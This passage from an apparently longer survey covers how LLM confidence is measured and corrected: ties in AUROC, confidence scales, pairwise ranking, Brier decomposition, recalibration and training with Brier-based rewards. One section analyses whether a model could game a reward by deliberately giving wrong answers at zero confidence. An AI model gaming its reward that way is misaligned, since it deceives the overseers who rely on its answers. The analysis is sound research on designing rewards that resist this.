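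Half credit is the natural rule for ties in AUROC, since someone choosing between two tied answers could only guess. A group of tied answers appears on the curve as a sloping line, because lowering the threshold lets in all of them at once, right and wrong. *Refining Uniform Discrimination Metrics*, which deals with models of where species live, notes that the area under these sloping lines equals the pair count with half credit. Model 2's curve is a single line from the bottom left corner to the top right, with an area of 0.50. Joining those corners with a step instead would give an area of 0 or 1, depending on the direction of the step.

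With other measures, a sloping line can greatly overstate the performance of a method that produces many ties. Merdjanovska and colleagues showed this with the accuracy-rejection curve, which plots the accuracy of the remaining answers as one rejects more of the least confident ones. A larger area under this curve means rejecting uncertain answers works better. By convention, the curve ends at an accuracy of 1.0 when no answers are left.

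That end point inflates Model 2's score if the curve is drawn with straight lines. Model 2 has an accuracy of 0.50 with nothing rejected, and since all its answers tie, its only other point is the end of the curve at 1.0. A straight line between the two has an area of 0.75 under it and implies that accuracy rises steadily as one rejects more answers. But with identical confidences, one could only reject answers at random, and accuracy would stay around 0.50. A stepwise curve stays at 0.50 until the end and has an area of 0.50. Model 1, which has no ties, scores 0.83 with straight lines and 0.80 with steps, so the gap between the two models is 0.08 with straight lines and 0.30 with steps.

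Merdjanovska and colleagues found the same effect in real data. They compared five sources of confidence for Qwen3-32B on four classification tasks, including the film reviews mentioned earlier, where the model's stated confidence took only eight values. The table gives the average area under the accuracy-rejection curve.

| Source of confidence | Straight lines | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement among four samples | 0.808 (1st) | 0.683 (5th) |
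| Stated confidence | 0.758 (2nd) | 0.713 (4th) |
| Stated confidence in the better of two guesses | 0.757 (3rd) | 0.731 (2nd) |
| Average stated confidence over four samples | 0.741 (4th) | 0.734 (1st) |
| Token probability of the label | 0.723 (5th) | 0.723 (3rd) |

With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, agreement among samples fell from first place to last of the four sources tested. Agreement among four samples can take only a few values, and answers on which all four agree tie at the top, where the line to the end of the curve inflates the score most. Token probability hardly ever produces a tie, and its score stayed the same.

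Agreement also came last on AUROC, with 0.573, which supports the stepwise result because AUROC gives half credit for ties. Merdjanovska and colleagues want researchers to use steps for the accuracy-rejection curve, and the example of Model 2 shows why. They also describe steps as the default for AUROC, but that works only when there are no ties. A third option is to add a little random noise to each confidence, which randomly breaks ties and on average gives the same AUROC as half credit.

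In practice, ties also limit the choice of rejection thresholds. Rejecting the least confident 23.6% of Qwen3-32B's answers on the film reviews gives 97.9% accuracy, just short of a 98% target. The next available threshold rejects 39.7%, because a large group of answers shares the same confidence value.

Merdjanovska and colleagues address this by using the probabilities of the possible digits instead of only the digits the model writes. Suppose the model's first digit is a 9 with probability 0.7 and an 8 with probability 0.3, and its second digit is a 5 with probability 0.8 and a 0 with probability 0.2. The average first digit is 8.7 and the average second digit is 4, which gives a confidence of 87 + 4 = 91 instead of 95. The calculation wrongly treats the two digits as independent, but this matters little because the first digit has most of the influence on the result.

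On the film reviews, this turned eight confidence values into 630, and rejecting 28.1% of the answers was now enough to reach 98% accuracy on the rest. AUROC rose only from 0.661 to 0.670 on average over the four tasks. Most of the benefit came from having more thresholds to choose from. The method takes no extra queries, but it needs token probabilities, which many services don't provide.

### Does the scale make a difference?

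If models cluster their confidence scores on a few numbers, a different scale might spread the scores out. *Beyond 0–100* (Dai and Wang, 2026) tested this on six models, using general knowledge questions, school mathematics and questions that invite common misconceptions. Its main finding, also reported in *Rescaling Confidence*, is that a scale from 0 to 20 works better than the usual 0 to 100.

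On the 0–100 scale, the models used between 15 and 28 of the 101 possible values, and each model's three most common values made up 78% to 92% of its responses. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a confidence of exactly 100 for 68% of its answers, and only 79% of those were right.

The next table shows how well each model ranked its answers by confidence. Metacognitive efficiency, a measure from psychology, compares how well a model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones with how well the model does the task. Higher values are better.

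| Model | Most common value | Values used | AUROC | Efficiency, 0–100 | Efficiency, 0–20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95 (42%) | 21 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90 (36%) | 28 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| Qwen3-235B | 95 (51%) | 19 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.84 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 90 (39%) | 24 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 (68%) | 17 | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Qwen3-30B | 100 (56%) | 15 | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.68 |

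The AUROCs are fairly high considering how many answers have the same confidence value. A model that uses only a few values can still rank well if it gives its rare low ones mostly to wrong answers.

All six models did better on the 0–20 scale, as did a seventh, smaller one. A 0–5 scale was the worst for every model, so a scale can be too coarse, but adding values beyond 20 didn't help. Merdjanovska and colleagues also found that a shorter scale made little difference. With a 0–9 scale, Qwen3-32B put most answers on 8 and 9, and its accuracy-rejection score changed only from 0.713 to 0.716.

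Raising the bottom of the scale did more harm. When the scale ran from 60 to 100, GPT-5.2's efficiency fell from 0.92 to 0.69 and Qwen3-30B's from 0.62 to 0.43. The models' answers stayed near the top instead of spreading over the new range. The middle 90% of Qwen3-30B's responses covered only about 3% of the scale.

Models kept using round numbers on scales with unusual ranges. On a scale from 0 to 73, between 71% and 83% of the responses were multiples of five, and efficiency was lower than on the 0–100 scale. On a scale from 3 to 38, Qwen3-30B gave numbers clearly outside the range 21% of the time. Even changing the top value from 100 to 97 lowered efficiency slightly in every model, which suggests that 100 serves as a special label for certainty.

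The advantage of the 0–20 scale is consistent but modest, between 0.03 and 0.08. It was the same size when Dai and Wang added randomness to two models' output and when they reworded the prompt for GPT-5.2. However, they calculated efficiency by splitting confidences into high and low at a fixed cut-off, either 0.90 or 0.95 of the scale. A model that often gives 95 out of 100 has many responses exactly at one of those cut-offs, so part of the difference between scales could come from where the cut-off falls among the numbers the model uses most. AUROC would be a useful check because it uses every threshold.

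### Asking which answer is surer

Another approach asks the model for comparisons instead of numbers. People often find it easier to say which of two things is heavier than to estimate either weight. *Language Models Prefer What They Know* (Shrivastava, Kumar and Liang, 2025) applies this idea to confidence.

The model first answers every question in a set. The researchers then pair each question with several others chosen at random. For each pair, they show the model both questions with its own answers and ask, "Which question are you more confident in answering correctly?" The prompt requires the model to choose one.

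The last step turns these choices into a score for each question, as if the questions were players in a tournament. This is called rank aggregation, and Shrivastava and colleagues tried three methods. The first is the Elo rating, familiar from chess. Every question starts with the same rating *s*, and the predicted chance that question *i* beats question *j* is

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(s_j - s_i)/K}}$$

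After each comparison, the winner's rating rises by *K* times its predicted chance of losing, and the loser's rating falls by the same amount. With the researchers' default settings, ratings start at 1,000 and *K* is 400, so the winner of the first comparison rises to 1,200 and the loser falls to 800. If the winner then beats a question rated 1,000, it gains only 96 points, because its predicted chance of winning was 76%.

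The second method, the Bradley-Terry model, gives each question a positive score and sets the chance that *i* beats *j* at *sᵢ* / (*sᵢ* + *sⱼ*). It fits the scores to all the comparisons together instead of updating them one comparison at a time. The third, TrueSkill, works like Elo but also tracks how uncertain each rating is.

Finally, the researchers rescaled the scores so that the lowest was 0 and the highest was 1. The rescaled scores only rank the questions and are not probabilities, because the top question gets a 1 even if the model answers most of the set wrongly.

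The researchers tested five models from 2023 and 2024 on 250 questions from each of 14 multiple-choice sets covering science, law, economics and common sense. They compared the method with direct scoring, in which the model gives an answer and a confidence between 0 and 1, and self-consistency, in which the model does this 15 times, with some randomness, and the answers and confidences are combined.

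Their main measure was selective accuracy, which is the accuracy of the most confident answers, averaged over every possible share of answers kept. They also reported AUROC. The table shows both, averaged over the 14 sets, with TrueSkill representing the pairwise method.

| Model | Selective accuracy: direct / self-consistency / pairwise | AUROC: direct / self-consistency / pairwise |
|---|---|---|
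| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.762 / 0.774 / 0.823 | 0.575 / 0.774 / 0.856 |
| GPT-4 | 0.782 / 0.813 / 0.823 | 0.642 / 0.730 / 0.719 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.787 / 0.811 / 0.818 | 0.627 / 0.700 / 0.713 |
| GPT-4o | 0.840 / 0.854 / 0.871 | 0.698 / 0.774 / 0.763 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.853 / 0.865 / 0.864 | 0.685 / 0.726 / 0.713 |

Pairwise comparison beat direct scoring for every model on both measures. Shrivastava and colleagues report that, with the best of the three aggregation methods for each model, pairwise comparison raised selective accuracy by an average of 3.5 points over direct scoring and 1.7 points over self-consistency.

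The pairwise method's advantage over self-consistency is much less certain. It had a higher AUROC for only two of the five models. Its average AUROC was higher, at 0.753 against 0.741, but only because of Llama. Without Llama, self-consistency averages 0.733 and the pairwise method 0.727. AUROC and selective accuracy can disagree because selective accuracy also depends on how many answers are right, and self-consistency may choose a different answer from the one the model gives when asked once. AUROC is therefore better for comparing ranking alone, and on that measure the two methods are about equal for most of these models.

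In another test, the researchers showed GPT-4o only the questions and asked which was more difficult. Selective accuracy with Elo ratings fell from 87.2% to 81.9%, only 2.1 points below direct scoring with the answers visible. A good part of the ranking therefore comes from recognizing hard questions, and the rest comes from seeing the answers. Asking GPT-4o to reason before choosing didn't help, because it sometimes invented evidence for both answers.

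### The price of comparisons

Direct scoring takes one query per question. The pairwise method, with 15 comparisons for each of 250 questions, takes 3,750 queries on top of the 250 that produce the answers, and each comparison prompt contains two questions. Pairing every question with every other would take 31,125 comparisons.

Self-consistency takes a similar amount of computation, so Shrivastava and colleagues compared it with the pairwise method using equal numbers of queries. The pairwise method's lead in selective accuracy for Llama grew from 2.2 points with 5 queries per question to 3.2 with 10 and 4.9 with 15. For GPT-4o, the lead grew from 0.9 to 1.8 points and then stopped growing. The researchers attribute the limit to noise in the model's choices, which more comparisons of the same kind can't fully remove.

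Some of that noise is contradictory. A model may be surer of A than of B, surer of B than of C, and surer of C than of A, and no set of scores can agree with all three choices. If these were the only comparisons, the Bradley-Terry model would give A, B and C the same score, which reflects the lack of a clear order. Elo scores depend on the order in which the comparisons are processed. With the default settings and the order above, B ends at about 1,104, C at 1,075 and A at 821. Each has one win and one loss, but A comes last because its loss was the most recent. With many comparisons per question, these effects of order partly cancel out, and the three methods gave similar results in practice.

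A more basic limitation is that a question has no score until the model has compared it with others, so a chatbot that receives one question at a time would need a stored set of questions for comparison.

Deshpande, Cerezci and colleagues (2026), in *Have (A)I Seen this Before?*, tested a version of this by asking models in three ways how well they knew 15 topics. The models scored each topic directly, for example from 1 to 5, ranked all the topics together, or compared each topic with a fixed set of documents that experts had already rated. The comparisons with rated documents agreed best with experts' ratings of how much the models know about each topic, with rank correlations between 0.74 and 1.0. Ranking all the topics came second and direct scores third.

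This supports the idea that models are better at comparing than at scoring, but it is weaker evidence than Shrivastava and colleagues' experiment. The study covered only fifteen topics, and it judged the methods against experts' opinions of what the models knew, not against whether the models' answers were right. The most successful method also included some of the experts' ratings, which may have helped it agree with them.

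## How a model can rank well and still be badly calibrated

A strictly increasing function always turns a higher confidence into a higher one. Halving every confidence is an example. Applying such a function *g* to all of a model's confidences can't change its AUROC, because AUROC depends only on whether the right answer in each pair has a higher, equal or lower confidence than the wrong one. For any two confidences,

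$$g(c_i) > g(c_j) \iff c_i > c_j \qquad\text{and}\qquad g(c_i) = g(c_j) \iff c_i = c_j$$

Every pair therefore keeps its score of 1, ½ or 0, and the average stays the same. Afrin and Shihab (2026) state this as a proposition in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, a study of language models that grade other models' answers.

The same kind of function can ruin calibration. Take *g*(*c*) = 1 − *ε*(1 − *c*), where *ε* is a small positive number. It squeezes every confidence into the range between 1 − *ε* and 1 without changing the order. ECE is at least the difference between mean confidence and accuracy, so a model with accuracy *a* now has an ECE of at least 1 − *ε* − *a*. If the model gets 5% of its answers right, *ε* = 0.001 gives an ECE of at least 0.949. As accuracy and *ε* approach 0, the ECE approaches 1, the worst possible value, even if the AUROC is perfect.

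The error can go in either direction. If Model 1's confidences ran from 0.10 down to 0.01, as in the earlier example, its ECE would still be 0.445, but it would be badly underconfident instead of overconfident. A strictly increasing function can also repair calibration. If answers with higher confidence are right more often, replacing each confidence with the share of right answers at that confidence makes the model perfectly calibrated without changing its AUROC.

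Good calibration also guarantees very little about ranking. If a perfectly calibrated model's confidences vary, it must rank better than chance, because its answers at 0.8 are right more often than its answers at 0.6. But the confidences may hardly vary, and Model 2 gives every answer the same confidence, which provides no ranking.

### The four combinations in real models

Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*, tested 80 models on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam with subjects from mathematics to law. Their results for stated confidence include all four combinations of good or bad calibration with good or bad ranking.

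| Model | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Calibration | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning mode | 88.0% | 0.025 | 0.778 | good | good |
| o1-mini | 71.3% | 0.218 | 0.776 | bad | good |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 91.5% | 0.075 | 0.578 | fairly good | bad |
| Gemma 3 1B | 17.5% | 0.782 | 0.513 | bad | bad |

Qwen3-235B and o1-mini rank their answers almost equally well, yet o1-mini's ECE is nearly nine times as large. Phi-4-reasoning has a fairly low ECE but ranks its answers only a little better than chance.

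The accuracies in the table are probably too high. Tao and colleagues dropped responses when their software couldn't extract both an answer and a confidence, which removed an average of 17% of responses. In their text, they report an accuracy of 67% for Qwen3-235B, compared with 88% in the table, and the dropped responses may explain the difference. If so, the model's calibration also looks better than it would to someone who had to deal with every response.

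The researchers also measured confidence from the wording of the answers. Another model, Llama 4 Maverick, read each response and judged how certain it sounded from phrases such as "probably" and "might". Across the 80 models, the ECE and AUROC of this measure were almost uncorrelated. This is partly an artifact, because very small models often ignored the instructions and the judge tended to score those responses as uncertain. Many of those responses were also wrong, so the small models appeared to rank well. Qwen3-0.6B, for example, had an AUROC of 0.763 by this measure and only 0.526 for the confidence it stated.

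When models state their confidence, the weakest ones tend to be bad at both calibration and ranking. The models with an ECE above 0.6 all have an AUROC close to 0.5. Calibration and ranking are less closely linked among the stronger models, as the comparison of Qwen3-235B with o1-mini shows.

### The Brier score

The Brier score combines calibration and ranking in a single number. The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed it in 1950 for weather forecasts. It is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome:

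$$\text{BS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i - y_i)^2$$

Here *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better, and a perfect score is 0.

Model 1 scores 0.426 on the ten questions, where lower is better. Its penalty is almost zero for each right answer but between 0.81 and 0.90 for each wrong one. Model 2 has a penalty of 0.25 on every answer, so it scores 0.25. It therefore does better on this measure, even though its confidence carries no information and Model 1 ranks its answers almost perfectly.

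The Brier score rewards honest probabilities. If an answer has a chance *p* of being right, the expected penalty for a confidence *c* is

$$p(1-c)^2 + (1-p)c^2 = (c-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

If a model gives confidence *c* to an answer that has probability *p* of being correct, its expected Brier score is (*c* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*). This is smallest when *c* equals *p*, and statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule. The second term remains even when *c* equals *p*, and it is largest when *p* is 0.5.

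The same algebra works for groups of answers. Let *k* number the different confidence values, with *n*ₖ answers at confidence *c*ₖ, of which a share *o*ₖ are right, and let *ō* be the overall accuracy. The score then splits into three parts:

$$\text{BS} = \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(c_k - o_k)^2}_{\text{reliability}} \;-\; \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(o_k - \bar{o})^2}_{\text{resolution}} \;+\; \underbrace{\bar{o}(1-\bar{o})}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

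Reliability, despite its name, is an error, so lower values are better. It is the squared counterpart of ECE. Resolution is high when accuracy varies widely across confidence values. Uncertainty depends only on the fraction of answers that are right, and it equals the score of a model that always gives its overall accuracy as its confidence.

Resolution is related to ranking but ignores direction. Take the earlier model that got 30 of 50 answers right at a confidence of 0.9 and 45 of 50 at 0.6. Its reliability is 0.09, its resolution 0.0225 and its uncertainty 0.1875, which gives a Brier score of 0.255. The resolution would be the same if the two groups' accuracies were swapped. AUROC does depend on direction, and it is 0.30 here because the order is backward.

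The split also works poorly when every confidence is different, as Model 1's are. Each group then contains one answer, so its share of right answers is either 0 or 1, and resolution takes its highest possible value however the answers are ranked. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) calls the unbinned split trivial in this case. Sorting the confidences into bins first makes the result apply to a coarser model that gives every answer its bin's average confidence. All of Model 1's confidences fall in the top bin, so its resolution would be 0 despite its nearly perfect ranking.

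### Correcting the numbers without changing the order

Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020), in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, avoid both problems with isotonic regression, which finds the non-decreasing function from confidence to probability that fits the outcomes with the smallest squared error. The procedure sorts the answers from lowest to highest confidence and gives each a value of 1 if right and 0 if wrong. Wherever a value is higher than the one after it, the procedure replaces both with their average, repeating this until the values never decrease.

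For Model 1, the values from lowest to highest confidence are 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1. The only values out of order are the 1 for question 6 and the 0 for question 5 that follows it, so both become 0.5. The corrected confidences are 1 for the top four answers, 0.5 for the next two and 0 for the last four. Only the two answers at 0.5 still have any squared error, 0.25 each, so the Brier score falls from 0.426 to 0.05.

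The correction also gives a cleaner way to split the score. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023), a later paper with the same main title, defines miscalibration as the original score minus the corrected one. Discrimination, the counterpart of resolution, is the score of a constant forecast minus the corrected score. Model 1's score of 0.426 is its miscalibration (0.376) minus its discrimination (0.20) plus the uncertainty (0.25). Model 2 has no miscalibration or discrimination, so its score is just the uncertainty, 0.25. Nearly all of the gap between Model 1's score and a very good one comes from the numbers it attaches to its answers, which a simple correction can change.

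However, 0.05 makes the correction look better than it is, because the correction was fitted to the same answers it was scored on. Suppose a model's confidence is unrelated to correctness, and it gives one right and one wrong answer. Half the time the right answer has the higher confidence, and isotonic regression gets a perfect score of 0. Otherwise it assigns both answers 0.5 and scores 0.25. The average is 0.125, even though no correction could average better than 0.25 on new questions of the same kind. A fair test therefore uses different answers for fitting and scoring.

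Isotonic regression isn't strictly increasing, since it can merge different confidences into ties, so it can change AUROC slightly. Model 1's rises from 0.96 to 0.98, because the one pair in the wrong order is now tied. Temperature scaling is a simpler correction that never creates ties. It divides the logarithm of the odds by a single fitted number *T*:

$$\log\frac{c'}{1-c'} = \frac{1}{T}\,\log\frac{c}{1-c}$$

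With *T* = 2, a confidence of 0.95 becomes 0.81. A *T* above 1 pulls every confidence toward 0.5 but can't move it across 0.5. Model 1's least confident answers, which are all wrong, would therefore keep a confidence above 0.5. Platt scaling adds a second fitted number that shifts all the log-odds up or down, so it can move those confidences below 0.5.

### Good order, wrong numbers: a large case

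Jiang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *What Confidence Routing Is Actually Doing*, tested isotonic regression and temperature scaling on answers not used to fit them. They analyzed discussions among three copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, working on 4,181 olympiad-style mathematics problems. Before each turn, every copy gave a candidate answer and its confidence in that answer, and the most confident copy then spoke.

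The 23,391 usable answers had a mean confidence of 79.0% and an accuracy of 51.8%. The researchers split the problems into two halves and corrected each half with a function fitted to the other, so no problem contributed to its own correction.

| Confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| As stated | 0.278 | 0.302 | 0.721 |
| After temperature scaling (*T* = 4.35) | 0.142 | 0.242 | 0.722 |
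| After isotonic regression | 0.008 | 0.208 | 0.720 |

Isotonic regression removed almost all of the calibration error and barely changed the AUROC. Temperature scaling removed about half of the error and left the mean confidence at 58.0%, still above the accuracy, as one would expect if many answers with a stated confidence above 0.5 were right less than half the time.

A model that gave every answer a confidence of 0.518 would have a Brier score of 0.250. Like Model 1, gpt-oss did worse than this uninformative model before the correction and better afterward. Miscalibration had raised its Brier score by about 0.094, while its ranking had lowered it by about 0.042.

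The ECE of 0.008 overstates the success a little. Jiang and colleagues warn that isotonic regression lowers this measure partly by construction. They got an ECE between 0.028 and 0.047 when they used bins that each held the same number of answers. The fall in the Brier score doesn't depend on bins.

The correction also changed how accurate the answers were at or above a given confidence threshold. Before the correction, 75% of the answers had a confidence of at least 0.7, and 59% of those were right. Afterward, 14% had a confidence of at least 0.7, and 91% of those were right.

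### Similar calibration, different resolution

*Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) reports the reverse case, in which sources of confidence look equally well calibrated but differ in how well they separate right answers from wrong ones. The researchers compared three sources in five small Qwen2.5 models: a stated phrase from a list of five, a probe on the model's internal state, and agreement among ten sampled answers. They tested the models on factual questions and mathematics problems, and registered their predictions in advance.

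They had predicted that agreement among samples would be the best calibrated and stated confidence the worst. Instead the three sources had nearly the same ECE, at 0.043 for agreement, 0.037 for the probe and 0.036 for stated confidence. These figures come from different sets of questions, because not every source was available for every question. The next table covers the 842 questions for which all three were available.

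| Source of confidence | ECE | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated phrase | 0.037 | 0.002 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Probe | 0.050 | 0.002 | 0.052 | 0.152 |
| Agreement among samples | 0.070 | 0.008 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

On the same questions, ECE and Brier score rank the three sources in opposite orders. Agreement has the worst ECE but the best Brier score, because its resolution is twice that of the stated phrase. The difference in resolution is 0.032, while the difference in reliability is only 0.006. The source with the best ECE is the least informative of the three.

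The stated phrases did well on ECE because their corrected values stayed near the overall accuracy of 28%. In nine of the ten combinations of model and question set, these values never went above 0.50. Ghosh and colleagues corrected the confidences separately for each combination. A source can gain some resolution from this correction alone, since a constant equal to the accuracy on each question set distinguishes easy sets from hard ones. The figures therefore don't show how well each source separates right from wrong answers within one set. The evidence is also limited to one family of small models.

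### What a correction can't do

Correcting a model's confidence requires answers marked right or wrong. Afrin and Shihab prove that no method can guarantee calibration on a new subject without marked answers from that subject, unless it assumes something about how the new subject relates to the old one. Suppose a model gives every answer in a new subject a confidence of 0.9, and either 25% or 75% of them are right. The confidences are identical in both cases, so a method that uses only those must give the same corrected number. The safest choice is 0.50, which is off by 0.25 either way.

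A correction also can't make a model's confidence rank answers well if it didn't already. Jiang and colleagues repeated their analysis with Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google. On the mathematics problems, its mean confidence was 83.9% and its accuracy 49.1%. Its AUROC was 0.440, so wrong answers tended to have slightly higher confidence than right ones. Isotonic regression lowered the ECE from 0.443 to 0.001, but the AUROC rose only to 0.530. Isotonic regression fits a non-decreasing function, which can't reverse the order of the answers, so it could only remove most of the differences in confidence between them. The result was close to Model 2, with nearly perfect calibration but almost no help in choosing among answers.

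Because the confidences ranked the answers badly, picking the most confident copy's answer at each turn gave a right answer 36.2% of the time, compared with 47.4% for picking a usable answer at random. These figures are based on the original confidences, but no non-decreasing correction could have moved a right answer above a wrong one that originally had higher confidence.

The effect of a correction is less predictable when it is moved from one subject to another. Afrin and Shihab tested 13 models as graders of short answers in eight areas, including school mathematics, computer code, summaries and trivia. They fitted corrections in one area and applied them in another 1,176 times. Platt scaling fitted in the original area did harm in 34% of cases, compared with 9% for temperature scaling fitted to just 16 marked answers from the new area.

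Small samples may have caused some of that harm, because the researchers fitted each correction to about 24 answers and tested it on another 24. The difference in accuracy between the two areas was a poor warning sign that a correction would fail. Its correlation with failure was 0.25, with a 95% interval that included zero, and it fell to 0.09 when a second model wrote the answers.

Corrections transferred better in other studies. In *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026), Platt scaling fitted on any one of three datasets improved the results on the other two, for all three sources of confidence tested. In *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026), corrections fitted on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, improved calibration on GSMHard, a harder set, but corrections fitted on GSMHard generally made calibration worse on GSM8K.

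The hard-easy effect would explain this pattern. A correction that lowers confidence a little helps on any dataset where the model is at least that overconfident. A correction fitted to hard questions lowers confidence a lot, which can turn mild overconfidence on easy questions into underconfidence. Success on three datasets may therefore mean only that the model was overconfident on all three.

Verbal expressions of confidence have the same problem as numerical ones. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, studied hedging phrases such as "I think" in 13 models on 11 datasets. For each phrase, they calculated how well the model's sampled answers agreed with the sentences that contained it. If a model used "I think" only where its answers were stable, the phrase had a high value, regardless of how people would interpret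 it.

The order of the phrases was fairly stable across datasets, with an average rank correlation of at least 0.68 in 11 of the 13 models. The phrases' numerical values shifted more. For GPT-5, values learned on one dataset differed from the agreement by an average of 0.11 on new questions from the same dataset and 0.26 on other datasets.

Much of the stable order came from the difference between sentences with a hedge and sentences without one. When Liu and Cohan left out the sentences without a hedge, the rank correlation fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, though it didn't fall for Qwen3-1.7B. A reader can therefore trust the presence of a hedge more than the choice between two hedges. The study measured agreement with the model's other answers, not correctness.

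### When two subjects are pooled

Ranking can also get worse if the same confidence level corresponds to different accuracy in different subjects. Suppose a model answers ten questions in law and ten in chemistry.

| Subject | Confidence | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 0.95 | 2 | 0 |
| Law | 0.85 | 0 | 8 |
| Chemistry | 0.70 | 8 | 0 |
| Chemistry | 0.60 | 0 | 2 |

Within each subject the ranking is perfect, with an AUROC of 1. Pooling the subjects gives ten right and ten wrong answers, or 100 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The two right answers in law have higher confidence than all ten wrong answers, which makes 20 correctly ordered pairs. The eight right answers in chemistry have higher confidence than only the two wrong ones in chemistry, which adds 16. The other 64 pairs are ordered incorrectly, because each has a wrong answer in law at 0.85 and a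 right answer in chemistry at 0.70. The pooled AUROC is 0.36, worse than chance.

A single correction for both subjects can't fix this, because it can't move 0.70 above 0.85. Isotonic regression maps both to 0.50, which leaves 16 of the 20 answers tied and gives a Brier score of 0.20. With a separate correction for each subject, all the right answers can move to 1 and all the wrong ones to 0, which gives a Brier score of 0 and a pooled AUROC of 1.

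The proof that an increasing function leaves AUROC unchanged assumes that the same function is applied to every answer. Using a different increasing function for each of two subjects can change how answers from one subject rank against answers from the other, and so change AUROC, while preserving the order within each subject. Fitting the two functions requires marked answers in both subjects, and applying them requires a way to tell which subject a new question belongs to.

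### What training can change

Researchers can train a model to state better confidence values instead of correcting them afterward. Unlike a correction, training can change how answers rank by confidence as well as the values themselves. Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025) trained GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1 70B this way in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*.

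They sampled several answers to each training question and measured how often the most common one appeared. They then looked up how often answers with that level of agreement were right, and trained the model to give the most common answer with that accuracy as its confidence. For example, if answers that appeared in nine samples out of ten were right only 60% of the time, their target confidence would be 0.6.

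GPT-4.1-mini's uncertainty estimates improved greatly on new questions from the same sets. On school mathematics, its ECE fell from 0.75 to 0.04 and its AUROC rose from 0.53 to 0.76. Accuracy hardly changed in these tests, so better answers can't explain the gain.

The researchers also trained the model to state the level of agreement among samples directly, without converting it to an accuracy. AUROC stayed about the same, but ECE was 0.27 higher on average. This is close to what the proof implies. The ranking came from the agreement among samples, and the conversion mainly changes the number attached to each level of agreement, so it affects calibration but leaves the ranking nearly unchanged.

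The study then tested whether learning to score single answers also helps a model choose which of two questions it is more likely to get right, and whether learning to make that choice helps it score single answers. The table gives AUROC and then ECE for GPT-4.1-mini when it scored single answers on three unfamiliar test sets.

| Test set | Before training | Trained to score | Trained to compare | Trained on both |
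|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.67 / 0.10 | 0.73 / 0.18 | 0.63 / 0.13 | 0.76 / 0.13 |
| MetaMedQA (medicine) | 0.71 / 0.23 | 0.75 / 0.18 | 0.69 / 0.27 | 0.79 / 0.15 |
| LegalBench (law) | 0.58 / 0.33 | 0.63 / 0.20 | 0.58 / 0.27 | 0.66 / 0.15 |

Training the model to compare questions did not improve its scoring of single answers, and after training to score single answers, it chose the question it would get right about as often as before. Training on both tasks gave the best ranking on all three datasets. On TruthfulQA, training to score single answers improved ranking, raising AUROC from 0.67 to 0.73, but worsened calibration, raising ECE from 0.10 to 0.18.

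Training on comparisons didn't improve the ranking, which is more surprising than its failure to teach calibrated numbers, since comparisons contain no numbers. Steyvers and colleagues conclude that the models learn scoring and comparing separately instead of basing both on one shared estimate of certainty. Llama's results partly fit this conclusion. Training on both tasks improved its scoring of single answers, but its comparisons were worse than after training on comparisons alone. With only two models, it is hard to say which result is typical.

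### Rewarding honest confidence

Reinforcement learning offers a more direct method. Reasoning models usually learn from a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lucky guess earns as much as a well-founded answer. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract the Brier penalty from this reward:

$$R = y - (c - y)^2$$

One might worry that a model could avoid the penalty by giving answers it knows to be wrong with a confidence of 0. The expected reward shows why this doesn't pay. For an answer with a chance *p* of being right, it is

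$$p - \bigl[(c-p)^2 + p(1-p)\bigr] = p^2 - (c-p)^2$$

The expected reward is highest when *c* = *p*, where it equals *p*². That maximum grows with *p*, so the model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating the true probability that it is right.

Some proper scoring rules don't work here. The logarithmic score penalizes a right answer by −log *c* and a wrong one by −log(1 − *c*). An answer with a 50% chance of being right, given with a confidence of 0.5, then has an expected reward of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19. A certainly wrong answer with a confidence of 0 has a reward of 0, so the model would get a higher reward by deliberately giving a wrong answer. Damani and colleagues prove that the method works for scoring rules with bounded penalties, such as the Brier score.

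The open model Qwen2.5-7B was trained on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one paragraph. One or both of the needed paragraphs were removed from two-thirds of the questions, so that the model would often lack the information to answer. The table compares training with the new reward to ordinary training and includes averages over six other sets of questions.

| Training and source of confidence | AUROC | ECE | Brier score | AUROC, other sets | ECE, other sets |
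|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward, stated | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Ordinary reward, token probability | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| Ordinary reward, separate classifier | 0.66 | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.58 | 0.24 |
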